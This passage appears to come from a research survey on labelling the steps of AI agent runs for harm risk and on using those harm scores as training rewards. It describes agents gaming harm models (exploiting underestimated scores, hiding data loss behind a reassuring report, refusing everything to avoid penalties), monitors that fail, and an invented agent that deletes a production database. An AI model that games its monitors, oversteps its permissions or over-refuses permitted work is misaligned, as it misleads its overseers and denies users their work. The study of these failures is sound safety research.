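The evidence for such guided searches is mixed at best. In one test, Iterative Unalignment used short look-ahead continuations to score partial texts and copied the high-scoring ones. Over ten token events, this was 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling, because the copies concentrated on a few prefixes. The result shows that a sensible score isn't enough if the copying destroys variety, but it doesn't rule out using a good harm model as a guide, since the score was the average log-probability of the target token rather than a trained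 estimate of $h$.

The loop can also preserve the harm model's blind spots. If the first model's training data includes no run in which a cleanup script deletes a database, the model gives such runs low scores and the search discards them early. The next training set then contains many harmless runs with cleanup scripts and almost no harmful ones, which seems to confirm the low score. Setting aside a tenth of the 160,000 rollouts for plain sampling helps only a little, since a route with a probability of 0.00005 would appear 0.8 times on average. Past incidents and test cases written by people are a better way to find such routes. For guiding the search, it is better for the harm model to score some safe runs too high than to score a dangerous route too low, because false alarms only waste rollouts.

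None of the experiments in the three papers involves an agent, and Parulekar and Liu list whole sequences of actions as future work. BOA's guided search for unsafe agent runs comes closest to such an experiment, though its score may not correct for the guidance. A first test on agents could use a sandbox task with an $h$ of about 0.001, for which tens of thousands of plain rollouts would give a reliable reference value.

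## Step labels made without sampling continuations

Steering the rollouts produces more harmful ones, but they still have to be run. Several methods use less compute by labeling steps from recorded or invented runs instead. For the 30-step example run, a model judge that reads every prefix once processes about 230,000 tokens, compared with about 7 million for judging all the rollouts. However, these labels often measure something other than the probability of harm from a given step onward.

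### Judging the step itself

The most direct way to label a step is to ask a person or a model whether it is harmful. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that operate phone apps. Its guard scores each proposed tap or swipe before it happens. Annotators could use the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action, but not later screens or outcomes, so the labels record whether harm is recognisable at that moment. The 150 harmful test tasks suit this kind of label because Feng and colleagues wrote them so that a single step, such as tapping "Send" or "Allow", reveals the harm.

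They banned hindsight to keep information about the future out of the labels. But a forecaster can safely learn from outcomes as long as it doesn't see them when it makes a prediction. The ban is therefore unnecessary for sound training, but it does change what the labels mean. Annotators won't fault a reasonable action that turned out badly through bad luck, but they will approve step 3 of the database run. They might even approve step 6 if the screen shows only a volume's ID and nothing indicates that it holds production data.

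On MobileRisk, a public test set for phone agents, the guard caught 76% of harmful cases and wrongly flagged 54% of harmless ones. Without the guard, the phone agent AutoGLM caught 44% and wrongly flagged 26%, so the guard caught more harmful cases but raised about twice as many false alarms.

Feng and colleagues also choose the guard's threshold to give a statistical guarantee. With a risk budget of 1%, at most 1% of proposed actions should, on average, be both harmful and executed. The paper slightly misdescribes this as a limit on the harmful share of executed actions. A guard that lets through half of all actions could meet the budget even if 2% of those were harmful. The guarantee also means little for rare harms, because if only 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful, letting every action through already meets a 1% budget.

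*DreamGuard* uses human-reviewed labels for the first hazard step, which depend on what an action would cause if executed. Its guard also learns a second target that reaches back to earlier steps. If the first hazard is at step $t_{\text{haz}}$, an earlier step $t$ within a fixed horizon gets

$$y_t = \exp\left(-\frac{t_{\text{haz}} - t - 1}{\rho}\right)$$

where $\rho$ controls how fast the target fades. All steps of a run without a hazard get zero. With $\rho = 2$, a long enough horizon and a hazard at step 6, steps 5 to 1 of the database run get 1, 0.61, 0.37, 0.22 and 0.14.

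These numbers depend only on the distance to the hazard, so the step that reads the log gets 0.14 although it didn't contribute to the hazard. But many safe runs also begin by reading a log, and in those runs the step's target is zero. A model trained on enough runs learns the average target, which is the chance of a hazard, with distant hazards counting for less. Safety critics in robotics predict much the same quantity. The model learns it from one recorded continuation per prefix.

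On test runs from *SafetyDrift*, the guard intervened before the first hazard in 96.3% of unsafe runs and flagged 3.7% of safe ones. All the false-alarm rates in that comparison are multiples of 1/27, so 3.7% is probably a single safe run. On ASSE-Security, where most hazards are immediate, the guard intervened before the first hazard in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. Without the fading target, this fell to 25.8% and false alarms rose from 9.8% to 24.9%, so the target seems to help.

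*StepGuard* gets its labels by generating synthetic runs. A planner model picks a type of risk and some tools, then writes a plan that designates one action as the first unsafe one. After simulating that run, the generator returns to the point just before the unsafe action and writes two safe endings. In one the agent refuses, and in the other it finishes the task another way. A fourth run uses the same tools for a harmless task, so the guard can't treat a tool's presence alone as a sign of danger.

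The generator sets in advance how each continuation of the shared prefix ends, so one unsafe ending and two safe ones don't mean that $h$ is one third. The guard can learn from them which action is unsafe in a given situation.

The resulting 4-billion-parameter guard classified 84.8% of steps correctly, averaged over two test sets, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.4. When guarding an agent on two benchmarks of attacks through tool output, it reduced the attacks' average success rate by 77.3%, while the agent's usefulness on ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 points. Usefulness fell more on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful user requests, where the guard lowered the agent's score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4 but also lowered its completion of harmless tasks from 70.9% to 52.8%.

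The method's characteristic error is that it labels every step before the planted action safe. For a forecaster, that label is wrong when a step is part of a gradual drift towards danger, as step 3 is. The guard did generalise across kinds of risk. A version trained on two of eight risk sources scored 74.9% on the other six, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight. However, the generator takes its risk types from the benchmark used in this test, so we don't know how the guard handles dangers missing from that list.

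### Letting risk build up over a run

Many datasets contain one verdict per run and no step labels. Copying the verdict to every prefix gives unbiased forecast labels if the target agent produced the runs. In *TRACES*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for applying the verdict less strictly, because the early steps of an unsafe run contain little evidence of danger.

They train a small recurrent network that takes as input another language model's internal activations as that model processes the run. The loss pushes the score of every prefix towards zero in safe runs and towards one in unsafe runs, with little weight on the early prefixes of unsafe runs and more on later ones. An extra ranking term penalises the network unless later prefixes of an unsafe run score higher than earlier ones by a set margin.

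The weighting changes what the score means. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the runs with a given opening turn out unsafe, and the loss gives those runs weight $w$ at that point. Ignoring the ranking term, the best prediction is

$$f = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

With $w = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, this is 0.09, so an opening that leads to harm half the time looks fairly safe. The score measures how much evidence of danger has accumulated, and it understates early risk by design.

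Li and colleagues compared their method with copied labels on ATBench, a set of recorded agent runs. The published percentages fit a test of 200 runs, 99 of them unsafe. If so, the guard warned early in 86 of the unsafe runs and 66 of the 101 safe ones with copied labels, and in 41 unsafe runs and 13 safe ones with their method. They conclude that copied labels make a guard raise too many alarms.

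The threshold may be partly responsible, though. When half the runs in a dataset are unsafe, the correct forecast for an uninformative opening is about 0.5, and any lower threshold will flag it. The gap is much smaller, 77.9 to 74.2, on a threshold-free measure of how well the scores separate safe from unsafe runs before they finish. Without the ranking term, their method scored 74.3, so the gradual weighting may contribute little.

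The ranking term also makes forecasts worse. In a version of the database run where the agent asks for permission at step 4 but later deletes the volume anyway, $h$ falls at step 4, and the loss penalises a network for predicting this fall.

Using activations from Qwen3-4B, the method scored 82.2 on the same threshold-free measure, while the best existing auditor scored 62.9. Most of the existing auditors were not trained to forecast from unfinished runs, so this comparison is weaker evidence for the labels than the one with copied verdicts.

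### Learning from the next prediction

Temporal-difference learning, the method behind the safety critics in robotics, also trains on ordinary runs. In the simplest version, the target for each step is the model's prediction at the next step, except that the target for the last step is the judge's verdict. A harmful ending first raises the prediction for the final step, then for the steps that tend to come before it, and so on backwards.

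This can help when harm is rare. Suppose half of all runs from some prefix settle on a plan to delete a volume, and one in 500 such plans destroys production data. The harm probability is 0.001, so 1,000 runs would contain one harm on average and often none. If the model has already learned from other tasks that deletion plans cause harm with probability 0.002, the 1,000 runs are needed only to estimate how often the plan arises, which can then be multiplied by 0.002. They give that frequency to within about two percentage points. Multilevel splitting benefits from the same multiplication. However, wrong predictions also spread to earlier steps. If the model has learned that deletion plans are harmless, it will treat every step leading up to one as harmless too, until it has seen enough bad outcomes to correct the error.

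*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses a smoother version to predict task success. (Choudhury's method, which averages the outcomes of matching runs, has the same name.) Each target mixes predictions from all later steps with the run's final result, and a second loss term trains the model to match the change from one step to the next. With a mixing parameter of 0.95 and no further discounting, the final result makes up at least 77% of every target in a six-step run, so the labels on short tasks are mostly copied outcomes. In a 20-step run, it makes up at least 38%.

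They also compared the method with rollout labels. For the rollout labels, they took one run per task and sampled 16 continuations from each step. They labelled a step a success if any of its continuations succeeded. For temporal differences, they sampled 16 whole runs per task. They used each reward model to guide a search for the best sequence of actions. The table shows the results for the largest search.

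| Task | Tokens for rollout labels, relative to temporal-difference labels | Score with rollout labels | Score with temporal-difference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 1.9 times | 70.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid world) | 2.8 times | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| Mathematics | 1.5 times | 70.1 | 73.4 |

The temporal-difference labels took less compute and did at least as well. (The paper's claimed eightfold efficiency gain is in the number of candidate answers sampled when using the reward model, not in labelling.) But the comparison favours temporal differences, because the "at least one" rule discards most of the information in 16 continuations, and because 16 separate runs show the model more varied situations than one run with many branches. WebShop also had only 100 test tasks, which gives each score a standard error of over four points.

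The savings should grow with the length of the run. At 30 steps, one run plus 16 rollouts from each step takes 6,990 steps, while 16 whole runs take 480, about a fifteenth as many. But when harm is rare, 16 whole runs will usually contain none, and temporal differences can only make better use of the harmful outcomes already in the data.

### Counting moves between states

If every prefix belonged to one of a few known states, we wouldn't need a neural network for this. We could count how often runs move from each state to each other state and solve for the harm probabilities directly:

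$$h(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,h(s')$$

with $h = 1$ for a harmful ending and $h = 0$ for a safe one. This model is a Markov chain, which assumes that the next state depends only on the current one.

Suppose there are two states, "routine work" and "holding a powerful token", and that recorded runs give these shares:

| From | To routine work | To holding a token | To harm | To a safe end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
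| Routine work | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Holding a token | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The first row gives $h_{\text{routine}} = h_{\text{token}}/6$, and substituting this into the second row gives $h_{\text{token}} = 0.044$ and $h_{\text{routine}} = 0.007$. Every routine step gets a small positive risk, including steps in runs that ended safely. The calculation takes almost no computing.

According to *DreamGuard*, *SafetyDrift* and a monitor by Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun estimate the chance of a future violation from hand-made states of this kind. The latter monitor is called ProbGuard, but it is unrelated to Huang and colleagues' guard for chat answers, which has the same name. Li and colleagues doubt that such states scale to open-ended agents, since someone has to define them for each domain.

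The typical error is to put different situations in the same state. Suppose a tenth of the steps in the token state follow a decision to delete something, and these steps account for all the harm. Their immediate risk is then 20% and the other steps have none, but the chain assigns 2% to them all. More data would make the 2% estimate more precise without separating the two groups. The classifier in *SafetyDrift* has this limitation because it works from tool names and file sensitivity. It can't detect, for example, whether the agent removed confidential details from an email before sending it, and it sometimes overrates the risk of harmless commands.

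### A credentials file and a blocked deletion

Two invented steps show how far these labels can differ. In the first, the agent opens a credentials file it has permission to read. No rule forbids this, but in five of 16 rollouts the agent then uses a token from the file and destroys the production data. In the second, the agent sends a forbidden request to delete the production volume, and a permission check blocks it. In all 16 rollouts the agent then reports the problem and stops.

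| Method | Reads the credentials file | Sends the blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, with a judge that checks the data | 0.31 | 0 |
| Annotator without hindsight | Harmless | Harmful |
| First hazard step | No | Yes, since executing it would destroy data |
| Planted unsafe action | Safe, unless the plan designates it as unsafe | Unsafe, if the plan designates it |
| Verdict on the whole run | Depends on how this run ended | Depends on whether attempts count |
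| Temporal differences | About 0.31, if the model has learned well | About 0, if the model has learned well |
| Markov chain | Average risk of its state | Average risk of its state |

A model judge would probably give the same labels as the annotator. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) prompts its judge not to flag "benign read-only operations merely because harm is conceivable" and to check whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope. The delete request was outside that scope.

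Both kinds of label are useful here. Blocking every step with an $h$ of 0.31 would stop 11 harmless continuations for every five harmful ones, so it seems better to allow the read and ask for confirmation before the agent uses the token. The delete request has an $h$ of zero only because of the permission check. Without the check, the agent would have destroyed the data, and an operator would want to know that it tried. A rollout judge that counts attempts as harm would flag the attempt, but its labels would no longer measure the chance of losing data.

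### When rollouts are worth the price

Searches up to October 2026 found no study that trains one model on rollout labels and another on judge labels from the same agent safety runs. Much of the data doesn't allow this comparison. Li and colleagues note that their benchmarks consist of synthetic recorded runs without a working environment, so nobody can continue a run from the middle.

*DreamGuard* provides the closest comparison on safety data, between its own method and Li and colleagues', neither of which samples continuations. Both were trained on the same *SafetyDrift* runs and caught 96.3% of the unsafe test runs, but the method trained on whole-run verdicts flagged 33.3% of the safe ones, compared with 3.7% for the one trained on step labels. The two systems also differ in design, so the labels may not explain the gap in false alarms. In the same experiments, the F1 score of Li and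 colleagues' method fell from 87.1 on *SafetyDrift* to 27.3 on another benchmark, so ranking methods by scores from different benchmarks would be meaningless.

The choice can still depend on the monitor's purpose. If the monitor is meant to block forbidden actions, direct judgement labels the right property with a small fraction of the compute, and rollouts add little. For early warning, someone with a large store of the target agent's own runs should probably start with copied verdicts or temporal differences, which need no new continuations. Rollouts become worth running at prefixes that look dangerous but rarely occur in the stored runs, because restarting the agent there produces harmful outcomes that the stored runs lack.

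Sampling one continuation per prefix is also a low-compute way to check a forecaster trained on other labels. Suppose the forecaster scores 400 prefixes at about 0.05. If the scores are right, about 20 of the 400 continuations will end in harm, give or take four or five, so 60 would show that the forecaster seriously underestimates the risk. This check takes fewer continuations than the 464 needed to label every step of a single 30-step run.

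## What happens when step harm scores become a training reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat the steps that received higher numerical rewards. A harm model could supply part of the reward, so the agent learns to avoid risky steps before they cause damage. The result depends heavily on how developers convert the harm score into a reward.

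### Charging for risk or for changes in risk

The obvious choice is to subtract the harm probability after every step, for a reward of $-h(x_t)$. The alternative is to reward the fall in risk, $h(x_{t-1}) - h(x_t)$, which charges a step only for the risk it adds. On the database run, the two rewards are:

| Step | $h$ after the step | Subtracting the level | Rewarding the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
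| 1, reads the log | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, reruns the script | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 3, settles on deletion | 0.625 | −0.625 | −0.5 |
| 4, finds the token | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.125 |
| 5, tests the token | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 6, deletes the volume | 1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Total | | −3.25 | −1 |

Subtracting the level penalizes the decision at step 3 again at steps 4, 5 and 6, because the risk it created is still there. It also subtracts 0.75 for the harmless token test, so the agent could increase its total reward by deleting the volume without testing the token first.

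Long, careful work does even worse. A 30-step run whose risk stays at 0.05 until it ends safely pays $29 \times 0.05 = 1.45$, while a run that destroys the database in its first step and stops pays only 1. If $h$ is exact for the agent in training, the expected total penalty over a run of $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} h(x_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[T \cdot J(\tau)\right]$$

because each $h(x_t)$ is the average verdict on runs that pass through that prefix, and the sum counts a harmful verdict once per step. A harm at step 30 therefore costs five times as much as the same harm at step 6, and the agent can reduce its penalty by ending runs sooner.

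Without discounting, the second reward sums to $h(x_0) - J(\tau)$, the starting risk minus the final outcome, because the intermediate risks cancel.

The agent's actions in a run don't change the starting risk $h(x_0)$, so only the final outcome affects the total reward. If both runs start at a risk of 0.05, the long safe run gets 0.05 and the run with the immediate deletion gets −0.95. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same distinction between a reward that returns a score's current value and one that returns its improvement.

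Training must penalize increases in risk as well as reward decreases. If it only rewarded decreases, the agent could repeatedly plan a deletion and then drop the plan, earning a reward of up to 0.625 each time.

### Reward shaping and the end of a run

Rewarding the fall in risk is a case of potential-based reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can add a reward of the form

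$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing which policy is best. Here $s$ and $s'$ are successive states, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$, the potential, can be any function of the state. For an agent, the state is the prefix together with its environment, and we set $\Phi = -h$. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the task.

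The theorem holds for any potential, including one computed from an inaccurate harm model. A bad harm model can slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

The potential must be zero once a run has ended. The shaping rewards then add up to $h(x_0)$ for every run, including the harmful ones. In the database run, the deletion would get a reward of 0.75, because the potential rises from $-0.75$ to zero when the run ends. Training therefore needs a separate penalty term, $-J(\tau)$, for harm that actually happens. With that penalty, the deletion gets $0.75 - 1 = -0.25$, as in the table.

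If the harm model, rather than the judge, scores the finished run, the total becomes $f(x_0) - f(x_T)$, where $f$ is the model's prediction. An agent that destroys the data and writes a reassuring final report might then receive only a small penalty.

Discounting requires a small correction. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the plain difference $h(x_{t-1}) - h(x_t)$ equals the proper shaping reward minus $(1-\gamma)\,h(x_t)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the plain difference still includes one hundredth of the level penalty at every step.

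The harm model can also change during training. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) rederives an extension of the theorem to potentials that vary over time. The simplest way to apply this is to keep the harm model fixed within each agent run, so that the reward adjustments still cancel.

### When step scores help

Since the total depends only on the outcome, step scores have no effect on training methods that use only the total. In its basic form, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several attempts at the same task and compares their total rewards. $h(x_0)$ is the same for every attempt, so it cancels, and training on the shaped reward is equivalent to training on $-J$ alone.

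Step scores matter when training credits each step separately. One method credits a step with all the reward that follows it. For step 3 of the database run, the credit is $0.125 - 1 = -0.875$ if the data is lost and $0.125$ if the agent recovers, which averages −0.5 over the eight rollouts. Errors in the harm model cancel out when comparing actions at step 3, because they shift the credit for every possible action equally. But the agent learns about a harm only once it occurs.

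The other method credits the step only with its own change in score, which is −0.5 every time. This gives a signal even if no run ends in harm, which is the main reason to use a harm model for rare harms. However, the credit is only as accurate as the harm model, and an agent can earn reward by finding steps whose harm the model underestimates. Many algorithms mix the two methods, which reduces both problems but doesn't eliminate them.

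### Exploiting the harm model's errors

Training an agent to get low harm scores favours plans whose harm is underestimated, even if the scoring errors are random. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a harm probability of 0.1, and the harm model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest of the 1,000 scores will be around 0.003. The agent will tend to settle on that plan, although it is as dangerous as the others. Choudhury's reward model for household tasks failed in a similar way, with predicted reward rising while actual success fell.

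In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of exploitation in single chat answers. They trained two chat models with GRPO, using a commercial judge called Jev that returns a probability $p$ that a finished answer helps cause harm. On harmful prompts the reward was $1-p$. Here $p$ expresses the judge's uncertainty about a finished text, whereas $h$ is the chance that harm will follow.

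In a comparison with human labels before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers as safe and never confidently flagged a harmless one. A model in training could therefore gain from Jev's confident errors only by giving harmful answers that Jev passes. During training, a second guard, Qwen3Guard, checked for such answers. They became rarer in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. In the main run with Llama-3.1-8B, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of the answers to harmful prompts. Harm that Jev could detect mostly fell faster, so a larger share of the remaining harm was the kind Jev misses.

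A yes-or-no reward from the same judge, worth 1 if $p$ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, had the opposite effect, raising the confidently passed harm by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two Llama runs. The success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a standard safety test, still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so the problem would not have been visible from that benchmark alone. One possible reason for the increase is that in 92% of the groups of eight answers to harmful prompts, all eight received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those groups. Under the probability reward, this happened in 70% to 75% of groups.

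This is some evidence for using soft harm scores as a reward without thresholding them. But Lee and colleagues tested the yes-or-no version on only one model, and the size of the effect is uncertain. When people audited two runs with the probability reward, they labelled as harmful only 13.3% of the answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The automated figures may therefore be several times too high.

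A probability reward doesn't guarantee protection either. When the open guard model WildGuard replaced Jev, confidently passed harm, as judged by a third model, gpt-oss-120b, rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of two runs. Most of the answers behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. A tool-using agent might similarly promise to check a volume's name and then delete the volume without checking.

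Keeping the judge's verdict on finished runs in the reward limits what an agent can gain from the harm model's errors, but not what it can gain from the judge's. A stronger judge may not help much. In the audit, people labelled as harmful ten of the answers that Jev had confidently passed, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. Where possible, checks on real outcomes, such as whether the production tables still exist, avoid this shared weakness. Otherwise, people have to read some of the runs that every model rates safe.

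Fresh rollouts can find prefixes that the harm model scores too low, and they also correct for changes in the agent's behaviour since the original labelling. After each round of training, a team can repeat the earlier check by sampling one continuation from each of 400 low-scored prefixes that the new agent reaches. At 15 steps per continuation and ten seconds per step, each check takes about 17 hours of machine time. The team can then retrain the harm model on the new labels or limit how much the agent may change between checks, though this limit also slows its improvement on the task.

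### Agents that stop acting

An agent that refuses every task has a harm probability near zero, so it receives the highest possible reward for avoiding harm. A more accurate harm model would not change that. Training needs a separate reward for completing the task.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how severe the problem can be. In an experiment on single answers, its team trained the chat model Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts with two different rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 if the full-answer version of Qwen3Guard considered both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The mixed reward used a helpfulness score from another model, but gave at most −5 to a refusal and at most −10 to unsafe content. The results without visible reasoning were:

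| Model | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Mixed reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. If the refusal rate was calculated over all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only model must have refused at least 135 (64%) of the benign ones.

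The mixed reward nearly eliminated refusals, but one judge rated 13.5% of the answers unsafe. The reward may have encouraged some of these unsafe answers. Suppose a refusal scores −5, a safe answer scores 0 for helpfulness, and unsafe content carries a penalty of 10. An answer with a probability $q$ of being unsafe then has an expected reward of $-10q$, which is better than refusing whenever $q$ is below one half. Raising the penalty to 100 would lower that limit to 5%, but would probably bring back many refusals.

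The same trade-off applies to agents. If completing a task adds 1 to the reward and causing harm subtracts $\lambda$, an action increases the expected reward when it raises the chance of success by more than $\lambda$ times the harm probability it adds. An operator who would accept at most one lost database per 10,000 completed tasks needs $\lambda = 10{,}000$. With that setting, an error of 0.001 in the harm model's probability estimate changes the reward by 10, ten times the reward for completing the task.

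Lee and colleagues also had to add a reward for helpfulness. In two runs with the safety reward alone, the trained Llama's answers won only 23% and 34% of comparisons with the untrained model's answers. With a helpfulness reward on benign and general prompts, they won 59% and 53%, and attacks succeeded at most 3.3% of the time. But excessive refusal remained a problem on borderline prompts. Qwen2.5-7B refused 17.9% of these before training. After training with the helpfulness reward, it refused 70.2% in one run and 26.6% in the other.

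### Noise in small changes

Most steps change the risk very little, so errors in the two scores can easily exceed the change between them. If each score has an independent random error of 0.01, a step that raises the risk from 0.001 to 0.002 has to occur about 800 times before its average penalty is two standard errors from zero. With the error of about 0.09 estimated earlier for ProbGuard, it would have to occur about 65,000 times, and even then systematic errors would not average out.

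Some training methods amplify this noise. GRPO commonly divides each reward by the spread of rewards within its group. If the harm scores in a group all lie between 0.001 and 0.002, the meaningless differences between them then affect training as much as the difference between a safe run and one that loses a database does in another group. If the reward also includes task success, this matters mainly when the runs in a group all succeed or all fail.

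Ignoring small changes breaks the cancellation. Suppose training ignores any change below 0.02. An agent could raise the risk in ten steps of 0.01 each without penalty, earn 0.1 for removing the danger in one step, and repeat. Rounding the scores before subtracting them avoids this, because a rounded score is still a valid potential. With levels at 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, for instance, most trivial changes disappear and the rewards over every cycle still add up to zero. However, the agent gets no early signal from a step that raises the risk within one level, such as from 0.2 to 0.4.

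### Training on reasoning steps and search queries

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, used rollouts to value individual steps, although the steps were pieces of reasoning before a single chat answer. For each prompt, a tree search tried up to four next steps at a time and continued them to final answers, with a budget of 200 search rounds. The model in training rated its own answers for safety $S$ and helpfulness $H$, both between −1 and 1, and combined them into the reward

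$$R = S \cdot H + 2S$$

A safe answer ($S = 1$) scores between 1 and 3, with higher scores for more helpful answers. An unsafe answer ($S = -1$) scores between −3 and −1, and the most helpful unsafe answer scores lowest. The value of a step is the average reward of the answers the search reached through it. Zhang and colleagues paired good and bad alternatives for the same step and trained the model to prefer the better one.

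After three rounds of training, Llama-3.1-8B's score for resisting jailbreaks on the StrongREJECT benchmark rose from 0.41 to 0.88 out of 1, and its win rate against GPT-4 on ordinary instructions rose from 26% to 39%. Only a small part of the safety gain came from training on individual steps. In the first round, training on pairs of steps produced a safety score of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for training on the same number of pairs of whole answers.

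The reward always ranks a safe answer above an unsafe one, but a step that sometimes leads to harm can still have a higher average reward than one that never does. Suppose one step always leads to a plain refusal that scores 1. Another leads to a very helpful safe answer nine times in ten and a very helpful unsafe one otherwise, for an average of $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 2.4$. Training would favour the second step as long as its harm probability was below one third. The search also favours some branches over others, as in Shen and colleagues' *COMPASS*. Here it favours those with high values, so even without the helpfulness term its averages would not equal $h$ for the model in training.

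*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) trained agents that could search a document collection up to three times before answering. On harmful requests, an unsafe final answer earned −1.5 and a safe one earned its helpfulness score, from 1 to 4. Each search query also earned 1 if a model judge considered it safe and −3.5 if not, with both values multiplied by 0.01. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent on one set of 919 harmful requests.

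| Training reward | Harmful answers | Helpfulness of safe answers | Runs that searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to ordinary questions only | 32.4% | 2.55 | 72.8% |
| SafeSearch | 2.2% | 2.69 | 21.8% |
| SafeSearch without the query reward | 8.9% | 2.42 | 41.9% |
| SafeSearch without the helpfulness score | 2.6% | 1.81 | 31.9% |
| SafeSearch without either | 3.0% | 1.84 | 15.3% |

The agent's accuracy on ordinary trivia questions stayed at 54.9%, so the safety training did not stop the agent from working in general. Blocking unsafe queries without retraining the agent reduced harmful answers only from 32.4% to 30.5%.

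The query reward has a surprisingly large effect for such a small term. An unsafe query reduces the reward by 0.035, while an unsafe final answer scores at least 2.5 less than a safe one. The immediate penalty may help the agent learn which action was at fault, but the comparison is worth repeating over several training runs. GPT-OSS-20B judged safety in both training and testing, so any harm that the agent learned to hide from it would not appear in the results.

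The query reward scores each query's own safety, and none of these four experiments uses the share of rollouts that end in harm as a reward. In an example from Zhan and colleagues, an agent asked how to kidnap someone in New York might search for recent kidnapping cases, intending to explain the legal consequences, then find operational details in the results and repeat them. A judge could reasonably rate that query as safe, whereas rollouts would show how often it leads to a harmful answer. Rollouts would also be fairly easy to run here, because the agent searches a fixed local copy of Wikipedia and makes no changes that would have to be undone.
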